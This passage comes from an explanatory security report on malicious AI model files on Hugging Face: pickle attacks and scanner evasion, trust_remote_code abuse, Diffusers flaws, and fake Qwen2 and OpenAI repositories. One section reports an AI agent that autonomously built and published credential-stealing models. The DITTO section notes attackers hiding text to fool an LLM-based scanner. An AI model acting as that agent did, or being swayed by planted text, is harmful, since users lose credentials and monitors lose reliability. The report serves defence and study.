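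Files that store only tensors load as before. Files that store a whole model object, including its classes, now fail to load unless the user turns the restriction off. Other files fail to load until the user adds the missing functions to the allowlist, and the error message explains how. This leaves the security decision to a user who mainly wants the model to work. A user who approves every function listed in the message without knowing what it does gets little protection.

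The restricted machine still follows instructions written by a stranger, and researchers have twice found serious flaws in it. According to OSV's *PyTorch*, an advisory in a public database of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could still run commands on a computer that loaded a file with weights_only on. Developers had been using the setting because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a second flaw, published in January 2026, that could let a crafted file corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed this one in version 2.10.0, so users need an up-to-date version as well as the right setting.

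PyTorch's setting also applies only to files opened with PyTorch's loader. It would not have protected someone who unpacked a nullifAI archive by hand and opened its contents with Python's own pickle module.

### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

A single allowlist for all models is bound to omit something that some of them need. Kellas and colleagues were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one file needed something that PyTorch's restricted loader blocks. Users had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

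The researchers' alternative, PickleBall, builds a separate allowlist for each library from that library's source code. The idea is that a file from, say, a speech-recognition library should need only the functions that rebuild that library's own objects. PickleBall makes two lists, one of what a file may import and a shorter one of the functions it may call.

PickleBall starts with the library's model class. If the class specifies a function for pickle to call, PickleBall adds that function to the lists of allowed imports and allowed calls. If not, it adds the class to the import list, then examines the class's variants and the types of the values it stores. It repeats this until it finds nothing new. In the researchers' small example, a model contains a tensor, and the tensor specifies a function that reads weights. A file may therefore import the model class, and may import and call the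 weight-reading function. It may not call `print`, because rebuilding the library's objects never requires `print`.

When a file tries to import something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if the file or the user's program later tries to use the placeholder. Many files contain leftovers from training that aren't needed to run the model, and the placeholders let these files load. This approach also stops attacks that hide a forbidden function inside the finished model for the user's program to call later.

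To test PickleBall, the researchers collected 252 benign models from Hugging Face, made with 16 different libraries, and 84 malicious ones. Scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two. They counted a benign model as loaded only if it gave the same result on a test input as it did when loaded with ordinary pickle.

| | Malicious models blocked | Benign models loaded |
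|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's weights_only | 84 of 84 (100%) | 157 of 252 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 (100%) | 201 of 252 (79.8%) |

PickleBall and PyTorch's loader both blocked every attack, but PickleBall loaded more benign models. The entire difference comes from four libraries whose models PyTorch's loader could not open at all. For the other twelve, PyTorch's loader opened all 157 models and PickleBall opened 155. Two libraries for recognising objects in images, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11, account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mostly because their files refer to the same class by different names. Without them, PickleBall would have loaded 182 of 189 models, or 96%, compared with 79.8% overall. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of models in the test, and fixing the naming problem could raise it considerably.

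The perfect score against malicious models also calls for some caution, because nearly all of them were attacks that a scanner had already recognised, and their creators had no reason to plan for PickleBall. PickleBall's lists permitted 61 or more functions, while a typical model in the test called two. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, as attackers have done with other kinds of software. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall but do not claim to rule it out.

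PickleBall runs quickly, taking a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and adding about 2% to the time spent reading a pickle. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them properly, so library developers would have some work to do before adopting it.

### How much pickle is left

New models use pickle much less than older ones. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories that were created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files. The most popular pickle file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month, and Nvidia and IBM had also published pickle files.

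In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues had found pickle in about 44.9% of repositories, using nearly the same download threshold but including repositories of any age. The two results suggest that publishers of popular new models have largely moved to other formats. They do not show that pickle's share of the whole hub fell from 45% to 9% in little more than a year, since most of the older repositories are presumably still there. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) called safetensors the default format on the hub and announced that the project was moving to a neutral home under the Linux Foundation. The safetensors developers are also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may save models in the format.

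However, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of models have adopted safetensors. This may be because most repositories on the hub are obscure, and popular publishers' habits are not representative of them. The other 93.4% do not all use pickle, since a repository may hold GGUF files or no weights at all.

Download counts are more worrying, though the latest is from March 2025. Users were then downloading repositories containing pickle files more than 2.1 billion times a month, up from 500 million two years earlier, according to figures quoted in *PickleFuzzer* (2026). About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors. Hugging Face's Transformers library loads safetensors when it can, so many of those users probably never opened the pickle file. The other 400 million or so monthly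 downloads matter more because they were from repositories that offered only pickle, including 29 of the hub's 100 most downloaded models.

Pickle persists partly because it can store almost any Python object, whereas safetensors stores only tensors and short notes. PyTorch users are also used to pickle, and converting a model to another format sometimes causes problems. Publishers who do convert often keep the old file for people with older software. Some publishers even add pickle files to models originally released in safetensors. Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had done this to record the training settings.

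Library developers sometimes turn off PyTorch's restricted loader for all their users. The language library flair does this because its own models need functions that are not on the loader's allowlist. One of these models, which picks out names in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of its imports as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's instructions and then flair's source code to establish that it was harmless. Few users will do that before every download, so most have to decide how much to trust the scanner.

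## What malware scanners on Hugging Face catch

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the owner saves a change. One of its scanners is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, ClamAV detects many dangerous files but not pickle attacks. Hugging Face therefore added a tool that lists the functions and classes each pickle file would import and highlights suspicious ones.

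Security companies have since connected their own scanners to the hub, including Protect AI in October 2024 and JFrog in March 2025. VirusTotal announced in October 2025 that its results would appear beside files, with a link to the full report (VirusTotal, 2025). Cisco plans to scan every public file with an updated version of ClamAV. These scanners cover more than pickle files. Protect AI's also checks for attacks in files for Keras, a library for building neural networks, and JFrog's examines configuration files.

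According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each file gets an "ok" or "infected" badge, usually within a few minutes. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. If any file is unsafe, a warning appears, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. Someone who loads the model with a line of code may never see the page with the warning. An older Protect AI post, *Taking Security at Face Value*, reports that a program that loaded a flagged model received no warning.

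Hugging Face can also label a pickle file "caution", a level between "safe" and "unsafe". Qin and colleagues found scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories, of which 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 pickle files had no valid result. With a third of the scanned files marked "caution", users have good reason to start ignoring that label.

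### Lists of functions and isolated test runs

Most model scanners use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. A pickle scanner reads the opcodes in order and notes each function the file would import. In a file that prints "hello", it would find one import, `print`, and check it against a list.

A denylist is a list of functions known to be dangerous, such as those that pass commands to the operating system. ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist. This approach is weak because many harmless-looking functions in Python's libraries call a dangerous one internally, and the list's author has to find them all.

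Fickling, a scanner from the security company Trail of Bits, flags every function that isn't on its allowlist. An attacker can't get past it just by choosing an obscure function, but it also flags some harmless models, as PyTorch's restricted loader does.

PickleScan, the open-source tool behind the hub's pickle scanner, uses both lists. If a function is on neither, the user has to decide whether it is safe. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, doubt that most users know enough to do this, since a dangerous function can have a harmless-sounding name.

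The same function can also be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Files for the YOLO image models use it to fetch a function from their own detection layer. JFrog (2025) points out that an attacker could use it to fetch a function that runs commands. A scanner that checks only names must either flag both files or pass both.

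Dynamic analysis means loading the file in an isolated environment and recording its system calls. If loading a model starts another program, the scanner can detect this regardless of which function the attacker used. But this takes more computing power, and some malicious code does nothing when it detects a test environment. The environment must also prevent code from escaping, because the scanner is running a file that may be malicious.

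None of these pickle checks would reveal a backdoor in the weights. Attackers can also put their code in a separate file beside the weights. They did this in the fake Qwen2 models, and scanners missed the cryptocurrency miner.

### Known malware and new attacks

Scanners catch most familiar attacks. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports results for 85 malicious models that earlier researchers had collected from Hugging Face, although its description of the method gives the number as 64. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84. Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader, `weights_only`, caught all 85. ModelTracer, which runs files in isolation, caught only 63. Most of these models used `exec`, a Python function that runs text as code and appears on most denylists.

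Attackers who plan for the scanners do much better. PickleScan and ModelScan are free, so an attacker can test a file against them privately and keep changing it until it passes. Liu and colleagues looked for ways to get past four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, the hub's own version of PickleScan and Protect AI's online service. They tested three kinds of evasion:

- **Unusual packaging.** Model libraries can load pickle from inside many kinds of archive and compressed file. The researchers found 22 such routes in five libraries and sent an easily recognised attack through each. All four scanners missed it on 19 routes. The best, Protect AI's, handled the other three at least in part.
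- **Files that make the scanner fail.** Nine kinds of malformed file caused an error before the scanner reached a verdict, much as the broken nullifAI files had done. Seven of the nine got past all four scanners.
- **Functions missing from the lists.** The researchers found 133 usable functions in Python itself and in three common libraries. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of them, and the other three missed nearly all or all.

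The researchers ran these tests only on attack files, so they could not measure false-alarm rates. Only about half of the 133 functions let an attacker run code, and most of the rest read or wrote files. The hub's scanner lists unfamiliar imports for the user to examine, but the researchers evidently did not count this as detection.

Protect AI updated its online scanner after receiving some of these findings, so its figures may be out of date. But when Pradhan and colleagues tested 57 of the function-based attacks in 2026, months after the attacks became public, PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none.

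Pradhan and colleagues also devised three attacks. They added each one to 1,000 harmless models, producing 3,000 malicious files, and used 3,000 popular models as the clean set.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious files flagged | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Both lists | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 3,000 (100%) | 2,834 (94.5%) |
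| PyTorch's weights_only | Allowlist applied during loading | 2,039 (68.0%) | 54 (1.8%) |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file in isolation | 2,681 (89.4%) | 0 of 3,000 |

Fickling's perfect detection rate means little because it also flagged nearly all the clean files. PickleScan raised no false alarms, but that was partly to be expected because the researchers had checked that the hub's scanners, which include a version of PickleScan, did not flag the clean models.

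All three attacks depend on code outside the pickle file. The victim has to install a package or download an extra file, and for two of the attacks also turn off PyTorch's restricted loader, weights_only. The third attack replaces a trusted function on the victim's computer with a malicious one of the same name. An allowlist that checks only the name will allow it, and weights_only stopped 39 of the 1,000 files. However, an attacker who can persuade someone to install a package can often run code through the package alone. The experiment shows a gap in the scanners, but users who don't install unknown packages face less danger than the table suggests.

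The researchers could not upload thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face, so they tested its scanners with a few examples. ClamAV, VirusTotal, JFrog and Protect AI flagged none of the three basic attacks. Hugging Face's pickle scanner marked two as suspicious but missed the third, which replaces a trusted function.

Of the four model hubs that the paper reports as evaded, only Hugging Face had scanners that the attacks had to evade. ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models, and the scanner at OpenCSG, a Chinese hub, did not process the files.

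### Why harmless models set off alarms

Qin and colleagues tested their own scanner, DITTO, and three others on 959 clean and 92 malicious files. The malicious files included known malware, seven of the packaging tricks from Liu and colleagues, and two new attacks.

| Scanner | Files it could scan, of 1,051 | Clean files flagged | Malicious files called safe | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
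| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The error rates count only files that each scanner managed to scan. ModelScan marked seven malicious files as safe, and its 8.4% miss rate implies that it could not scan about nine others. A user who treated "no result" as "safe" would let through about 16 of the 92 malicious files, or 17%. PickleScan's 0% miss rate likewise leaves out the seven files with unusual packaging, which it could not scan.

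PickleScan caught none of the malicious files in the ShadowPickle experiment and every malicious file it could scan in this one. The two experiments used different files, but much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers counted PickleScan's warnings about unfamiliar functions. Qin and colleagues counted these warnings as detections, while Pradhan and colleagues apparently did not. Users must make the same choice about the hub's "caution" label. If they ignore it, they miss attacks that use functions missing from the denylist, but if they always obey it, they reject many harmless models.

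DITTO examines how a file uses each function, as well as the function's name. It first opens the file with the library a user would use, which helps it find pickle data in unusual packaging. It then follows the pickle instructions without executing the dangerous ones, and records how the file would use each unfamiliar function. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges whether that use is normal for loading a model. In the YOLO example, DITTO can detect that `getattr` only fetches part of the detection layer.

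DITTO wrongly flagged an average of seven clean files over three runs. In about a third of these false alarms, the language model flagged the file despite finding nothing malicious in its reasoning. DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors.

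An attacker might also hide text in the file to persuade the language model that the code is safe. When the researchers tried this in a preliminary test, DITTO still caught the attack, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might work. The same team built the scanner and the test set, so DITTO needs to be tested against attackers who have studied it.

### Flagged files and malicious files

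The largest published counts come from vendors. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025. It lists 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models, or about seven per flagged model, so the larger figure is a count of issues rather than of models or attacks.

Protect AI flags any code that could run, "regardless of intent", arguing that attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. That is a reasonable policy for a cautious customer, but it means the tally includes both attacks and ordinary models that need code. In its older post, Protect AI had found 3,354 models, out of more than 400,000, with functions that could run arbitrary code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. Protect AI gave evidence of malice for only a few, including one model that downloaded and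 ran a program from the internet.

In March 2025, JFrog reported that more than 96% of the models the hub marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false alarms. It also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. In its press release, JFrog claimed to have found 25 previously unknown ("zero-day") malicious models.

JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in finding fault with the others, but independent researchers have found similar problems. Qin and colleagues manually inspected all 21 popular pickle files that the hub had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. Obscure repositories may contain a higher share of real attacks, so the result does not show that every "unsafe" label is wrong.

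Research collections can contain false alarms too. PickleBall's set of 84 malicious models included a sentiment classifier that Qin and colleagues found to be harmless after inspecting it and running it in isolation.

### When malicious models are rare

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if almost everything it scans is clean. For example, if 30 of a hub's 3 million repositories are malicious, a scanner that catches all 30 but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones will raise about 30,000 false alarms. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true number of malicious repositories on Hugging Face.

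False alarms = 0.01 × 2,999,970 ≈ 30,000

Share of alarms that are real = 30 ÷ (30 + 30,000) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one alarm in a thousand would be for a malicious repository. If staff spent ten minutes on each alarm, they would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Half the alarms would be real only if the scanner wrongly flagged just one clean repository in 100,000. A hub that deleted everything its scanner flagged would remove 30,000 clean repositories along with 30 malicious ones, which is a good reason to show warnings instead.

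A hub could reduce the work by running a fast scanner first and a more precise one on the files it flags. At 4.2 seconds per file, DITTO would need 146 days on one computer to check 3 million files, but 35 hours to check 30,000. The second scan would not catch attacks that the fast scanner had missed. DITTO's false-alarm rate might also exceed 0.7% on the flagged files, since they would be the ones that look most suspicious.

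The same scanner is more practical for a company that uses 200 models, where it would wrongly flag about two. If malicious models are as rare among the company's choices as on the hub, each alarm is still almost certainly false, but someone has time to investigate two files. The company can even use a strict allowlist, because its staff need to approve an unfamiliar function only once for each model, provided they pin the version they approved. It can also reject pickle files altogether to avoid most of this work.

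Scanning is still worth doing on a hub, mainly because it takes so little computing time. In the DITTO experiment, the three older scanners each took a quarter of a second or less per file on a laptop. A hub can therefore scan every upload, while human researchers can examine only a small fraction. The scanners also catch most attacks that reuse well-known methods, which protects users from malware that takes no skill to copy.

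Researchers' reports also lead to removals, as in the nullifAI case, and to fixes. After Liu and colleagues reported their findings, the Keras developers closed one of the loading routes. Nvidia fixed another in NeMo, its toolkit for building AI models, but postponed work on a third for a year because it could not remove the danger without making the software unusable.

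## The fake Qwen2 models: code shipped beside the weights

In September 2026, someone began publishing models on Hugging Face that posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba. Python files in the repositories installed cryptocurrency miners, which use the victim's computer to earn digital money for the attacker. Researchers at the company Pluto Security traced 31 of these repositories to seven accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026).

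The attacker wanted servers with graphics chips and targeted owners who run models through Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for serving models from one's own machines. Someone who has just set up such a server may well load a tiny model first to test it.

Pluto discovered the campaign's first wave through backup files that the attacker accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. This implies that the first wave had about 12. The attacker later published a version with a script that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the host machine.

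The most downloaded repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped and deleted any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so deleting the miner might not remove the attacker's access. Antipov passes on advice to check the whole server and replace every password and key the server could reach.

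### Downloads and earnings

The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total. Qwen2-tiny had 28,412 of these by 28 October, and the other 30 averaged about 120 each. Pluto warned against counting each download as an infection. A single server may download a model several times, and some requests come from automated programs that never load it. Even someone who tried to load the model was safe if the library refused to run the repository's code.

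Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl, or roughly 16 cents per download. At an assumed rate of a dollar an hour per graphics chip, seven chips would earn that much by mining for a month. The attacker may have had other wallets, but the sum suggests that few machines mined for long.

Some infections were certainly real. Pluto saw nine machines, probably from a single cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Its researchers think the attacker speaks Chinese and was after money, based on comments in the code, control servers in Alibaba's cloud and the hours of activity, but they have not identified anyone. When Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy from another account was still available.

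### Why a model may need its own Python code

Weights are useless without code that specifies how to combine them. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains that code for many designs. Normally, a model's configuration names its design, such as "qwen2", and the library finds the matching code in its own files. But a laboratory that invents a new kind of layer may want to publish its model before the library supports it, in which case it can put the missing Python code in the model's repository.

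The configuration tells the library where to find this code, in an entry called `auto_map`. A simplified entry looks like this:

`"auto_map": {"AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_new.NewModel"}`

The name on the left is what a user's program requests when it wants a language model. The text on the right tells the library to supply `NewModel`, which it will find in the file `modeling_new.py`. Loading then takes five steps:

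1. The library downloads the configuration and finds the `auto_map` entry.
2. It checks whether the user has turned on trust_remote_code.
3. It downloads `modeling_new.py`.
4. It imports the file, which makes Python execute the statements in it from top to bottom.
5. It builds an empty `NewModel` and loads the weights into it.

An attacker's code runs at step 4. The file has to define `NewModel`, but its author can put any other code above the definition. This is how a repository without a model could install a miner. The script would already have run when loading failed at step 5.

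A genuine Qwen2 model needs no code of its own, because Transformers has included the design since early 2024. A supposed Qwen2 repository that requires permission to run Python is suspicious for that reason alone, though a user would have to know which designs the library supports to notice this.

### What the user consents to

trust_remote_code is off by default, so a model that needs its own code fails to load. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the resulting error message from Diffusers, which includes the name of the code file, a link to read it, and the setting to change. A user in a hurry can change the setting without reading the code.

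Once the user agrees, the code can do whatever the user's account can do. There is no allowlist of the kind PyTorch applies to pickle files, and choosing safetensors makes no difference. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) groups trust_remote_code with trust_repo, a similar setting outside Hugging Face, and describes running untrusted code during loading as a critical security concern.

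According to Antipov, the hub's scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect what the Python code in the fake Qwen2 models did. Ordinary Python files are also harder to judge than pickle files, since almost any useful program imports libraries and reads from the disk. The user's consent was therefore the only remaining safeguard against the attacker's script running on the server.

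Consent should also apply only to the version of the code the user approved. Zaban and Shani of Zafran found that some parts of Transformers recorded the commit hash when they fetched the configuration but did not use it when they fetched the Python file. If the owner published a new version between the two fetches, the library printed a warning but still ran the new code under the permission given for the old. Hugging Face's security team acknowledged the flaw.

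### The Diffusers flaws: a check separate from the load

Zaban and Shani also found flaws in Diffusers, which they called FaceHugger, that allowed code to run without the user's consent. In Diffusers, a user loads a pipeline, which coordinates the several networks needed to turn text into a picture. A repository can include its own pipeline code.

The library checked for custom code while downloading the repository. It then read the configuration a second time and decided which code to load, without repeating the check. Any difference between the two readings could let unapproved code through. Researchers found several:

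| Flaw | How the code got past the check | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | The loader turned an option that the user had left empty into the file name `None.py`. The check did not look for that file. | A user who loaded the attacker's repository |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The configuration changed after the check but before the rest of the download. | Control of a popular repository, and good timing |
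| CVE-2026-44513, code from another repository | The check searched the model's repository, but the pipeline code was in a different one. | A user who chose the attacker's repository as the source of the pipeline code |
| CVE-2026-44513, model in a local folder | Nothing needed downloading, so the library skipped the check. | A user who chose the attacker's pipeline code, or whose folder already contained it |

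CVE-2026-44827 looks the most dangerous in practice. It required no particular timing or unusual settings, and the attacker could make the pipeline work normally so that the victim noticed nothing. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44827 diffusers* (2026) lists Diffusers 0.37.0 as affected. The GitHub user Vancir reported the variants grouped under CVE-2026-44513. Some of these are less alarming because the victim had to name the attacker's repository as a source of code, though the library should still have required consent.

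CVE-2026-45804 is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. When a program checks something and uses it later, the check is reliable only if nothing can change in between.

In Diffusers, an unpinned repository could change between the request for the configuration and the request for the other files. In Zafran's local tests, the gap was about 0.3 seconds. An attacker could switch a repository to a configuration that called for custom code, then quickly switch it back. Each switch would catch only people whose first request came just before it and whose second came just after:

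expected victims per switch = first-time downloads per second × 0.3

Suppose a repository has 1,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly. That is about 0.012 per second, or 0.0035 expected victims per switch, so the attacker would need nearly 290 switches on average to catch one person. With 100,000 downloads a day, about three switches would be enough. Only downloads that still need files count, because the library skips the second request if everything is already in the user's cache. Anyone who began a download while the altered configuration was in place would get the usual error message, so the attacker has a reason to reverse the change quickly.

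Zafran reported its findings to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026. According to its timeline, the corrected version, 0.38.0, was released on 30 April, slightly earlier than the date in press reports. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* explains that the check had been inside the download function. The developers moved it to the place where the library loads the code, so code loaded without going through the download function is now checked too.

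Diffusers had nearly 200,000 installations a day when Zaban and Shani wrote their report. That figure includes automated installations and is a poor measure of how many people loaded models from strangers. The report describes no actual attack that used the flaws. Zafran sells products for managing security weaknesses, so it has an interest in publicising them. Still, anyone can confirm the basic mistake from the source code Zaban and Shani published.

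In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a similar flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, which let a malicious configuration file run code even if the user had explicitly set trust_remote_code to False. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) points out that organisations use that setting to examine models safely. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026). Underhill (2026) warned in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* that an attacker could have obtained cloud passwords and the keys for logging in to other servers.

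### An AI agent that published a credential stealer

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested malicious models on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. The agent was part of ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing computer defences. A person sets a goal, and ARTEX's AI agents plan and carry out the attack. ARTEX had been on GitHub since July, and Microsoft had already seen state-sponsored and criminal groups use it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

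The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, published a repository that imitated a small Llama model. An `auto_map` entry pointed to Python files that collected credentials, the passwords and keys a program uses to reach other services. Two pickle files contained the same attack, and the chat template contained a third way to run code. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickle route, and Transformers blocks the template route by limiting what a template can do. The Python files would still have run for anyone who turned on `trust_remote_code`.

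The code copied the environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Many server programs receive their credentials this way. The code also looked for a token that Kubernetes, a system for managing containers on many machines, gives to the programs it runs. It then saved everything to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled, using an access key embedded in the code.

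Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The code worked and published the agent's credentials, including an OpenAI key and a database password. The leak also contained the agent's task list, which showed that it was running a phishing server. JFrog used this material to link the models to ARTEX "with high confidence", but could not identify the person who had given the agent its goal.

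Five hours after publishing its first model, the same account, now under a different name, published an imitation of a Mistral model. This one had no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The folders and database settings that the code searched for suggest the attacker was targeting one particular model-serving platform.

Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day. Two were fake models, nine were malformed repositories that the agent had used to probe how a library loads tokenizers, and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no data from real victims in the last two, which is good evidence, though not proof, that nobody else ran the code.

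None of the techniques was new, but the agent changed its approach within hours, after what was apparently a failed or premature first attempt. A person would have needed more effort to do the same. The agent also ran an untrusted model on a machine full of live credentials, and its own attack depended on victims making the same mistake.

### Which defences would have worked

Leaving trust_remote_code off would have stopped the attack in the Qwen2 repositories and kept the Python files in both of the agent's fake models from running. Someone who wanted Qwen2 could still have used the real model, since the library already supports it. Someone who wants a brand-new design may have to wait until the library's developers add it. Refusing remote code also requires up-to-date software. An organisation using Diffusers 0.37.0 or an affected version of Transformers could have left the setting off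 and still run a stranger's code.

Users who do need custom code can read it before running it. A file that defines a neural network rarely needs to start another program, connect to an unknown server or collect environment variables, so a programmer who read a script that installed a miner would probably have become suspicious. But custom files can be long, and an attacker can disguise a harmful step or put it in another package that the file imports. Many people who use models also can't read Python well enough to judge the code.

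Reading the code protects users much more if they then pin the full commit hash of the version they read. Pinning would also have closed the 0.3-second gap in Diffusers. However, an `auto_map` entry may refer to code in a different repository, and pinning the model does not pin that code. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, to pin it. Pinning without reading offers no protection from a publisher who was malicious from the start, so someone who had pinned qwen2-tiny would have received the same miner every time.

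Isolation limits the damage if the code turns out to be harmful. The user loads the model in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords, cloud keys or private files, and deletes it afterwards. The agent's credential stealer would have found almost nothing there. Administrators have to set this up deliberately, because Kubernetes by default gives each group of containers a token, which is one of the things the code searched for.

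A container is weaker protection against the later Qwen2 version, which included a script for escaping to the host. Containers share the host's operating-system kernel, the central program that controls the hardware, so a flaw in the kernel or a careless setting can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape from. Neither prevents mining by itself, because the model needs the graphics chip and any code running beside it can use the same chip.

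Limits on outgoing traffic are the better defence against miners and reverse shells. A miner normally has to contact other computers to receive work and submit results, and a reverse shell has to connect to the attacker. If the server can reach only a short list of approved addresses, both fail, although the miner may still use some electricity.

That list usually includes Hugging Face, where the AI agent's code sent the data it stole. Other attackers had done this before. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package that stored stolen data in private datasets on the hub. ThreatRoundup therefore recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face while blocking requests that write to it.

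Such a rule is hard to enforce because the connection is encrypted. An ordinary firewall can detect that a server is contacting Hugging Face but cannot distinguish a download from an upload. The company would need a proxy, an intermediate server that decrypts and inspects the traffic. It may be simpler to have a separate computer download the approved version and copy it to a loading machine with no internet connection.

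## The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter and the reuse of deleted account names

On 7 May 2026, one of the top repositories on Hugging Face's trending list contained password-stealing software. The repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds and removes personal information in text. OpenAI had released the real model in late April, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026). HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems, discovered the malware and alerted Hugging Face, which removed the repository.

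The Python code in the fake Qwen2 models ran only if the user turned on trust_remote_code. The fake Privacy Filter attack only required the user to follow the directions on a model card, without any special setting or flaw in a file format. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the attacker had copied OpenAI's card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF about the model. The one difference was an instruction to copy the repository and run a script from it.

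The script first printed fake training output so that it looked like an ordinary model loader. A function presented as a check of the files' integrity then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to PowerShell, a Windows program that runs commands. The command downloaded more programs, the last of which stole credentials. On Linux and macOS the PowerShell step failed without an error message, so the attack worked only on Windows.

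The final program collected browser passwords and cookies, login tokens from the chat service Discord, cryptocurrency wallets, screenshots and keys for other servers. Some cookies keep a user logged in to a website, so a thief who has one may not need the password or a second factor. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it.

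The attacker could change the command on the text-sharing site without editing the repository. A scanner that examined only the repository's files would have found a short script but none of the software the script eventually installed.

### Popularity as evidence of trust

The repository reached first place on the trending list in less than 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads (nearly four a second) and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thought the numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated".

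The evidence of fake activity is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Real people choose such names too, but it is very unlikely that 98.5% of a genuine group of users would follow one of these two patterns. Some of these accounts also followed anthfu, an account that had also published malware.

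HiddenLayer has less direct evidence about the downloads. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts requests for certain "query files", so that one download of a model split into many pieces does not count as many downloads. For many models, the query file is the small configuration file. A program could raise the count by requesting this file repeatedly without fetching the weights, unless Hugging Face filtered out the repeats. As with the fake Qwen2 models, downloading the files did not infect a computer unless someone ran the script. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

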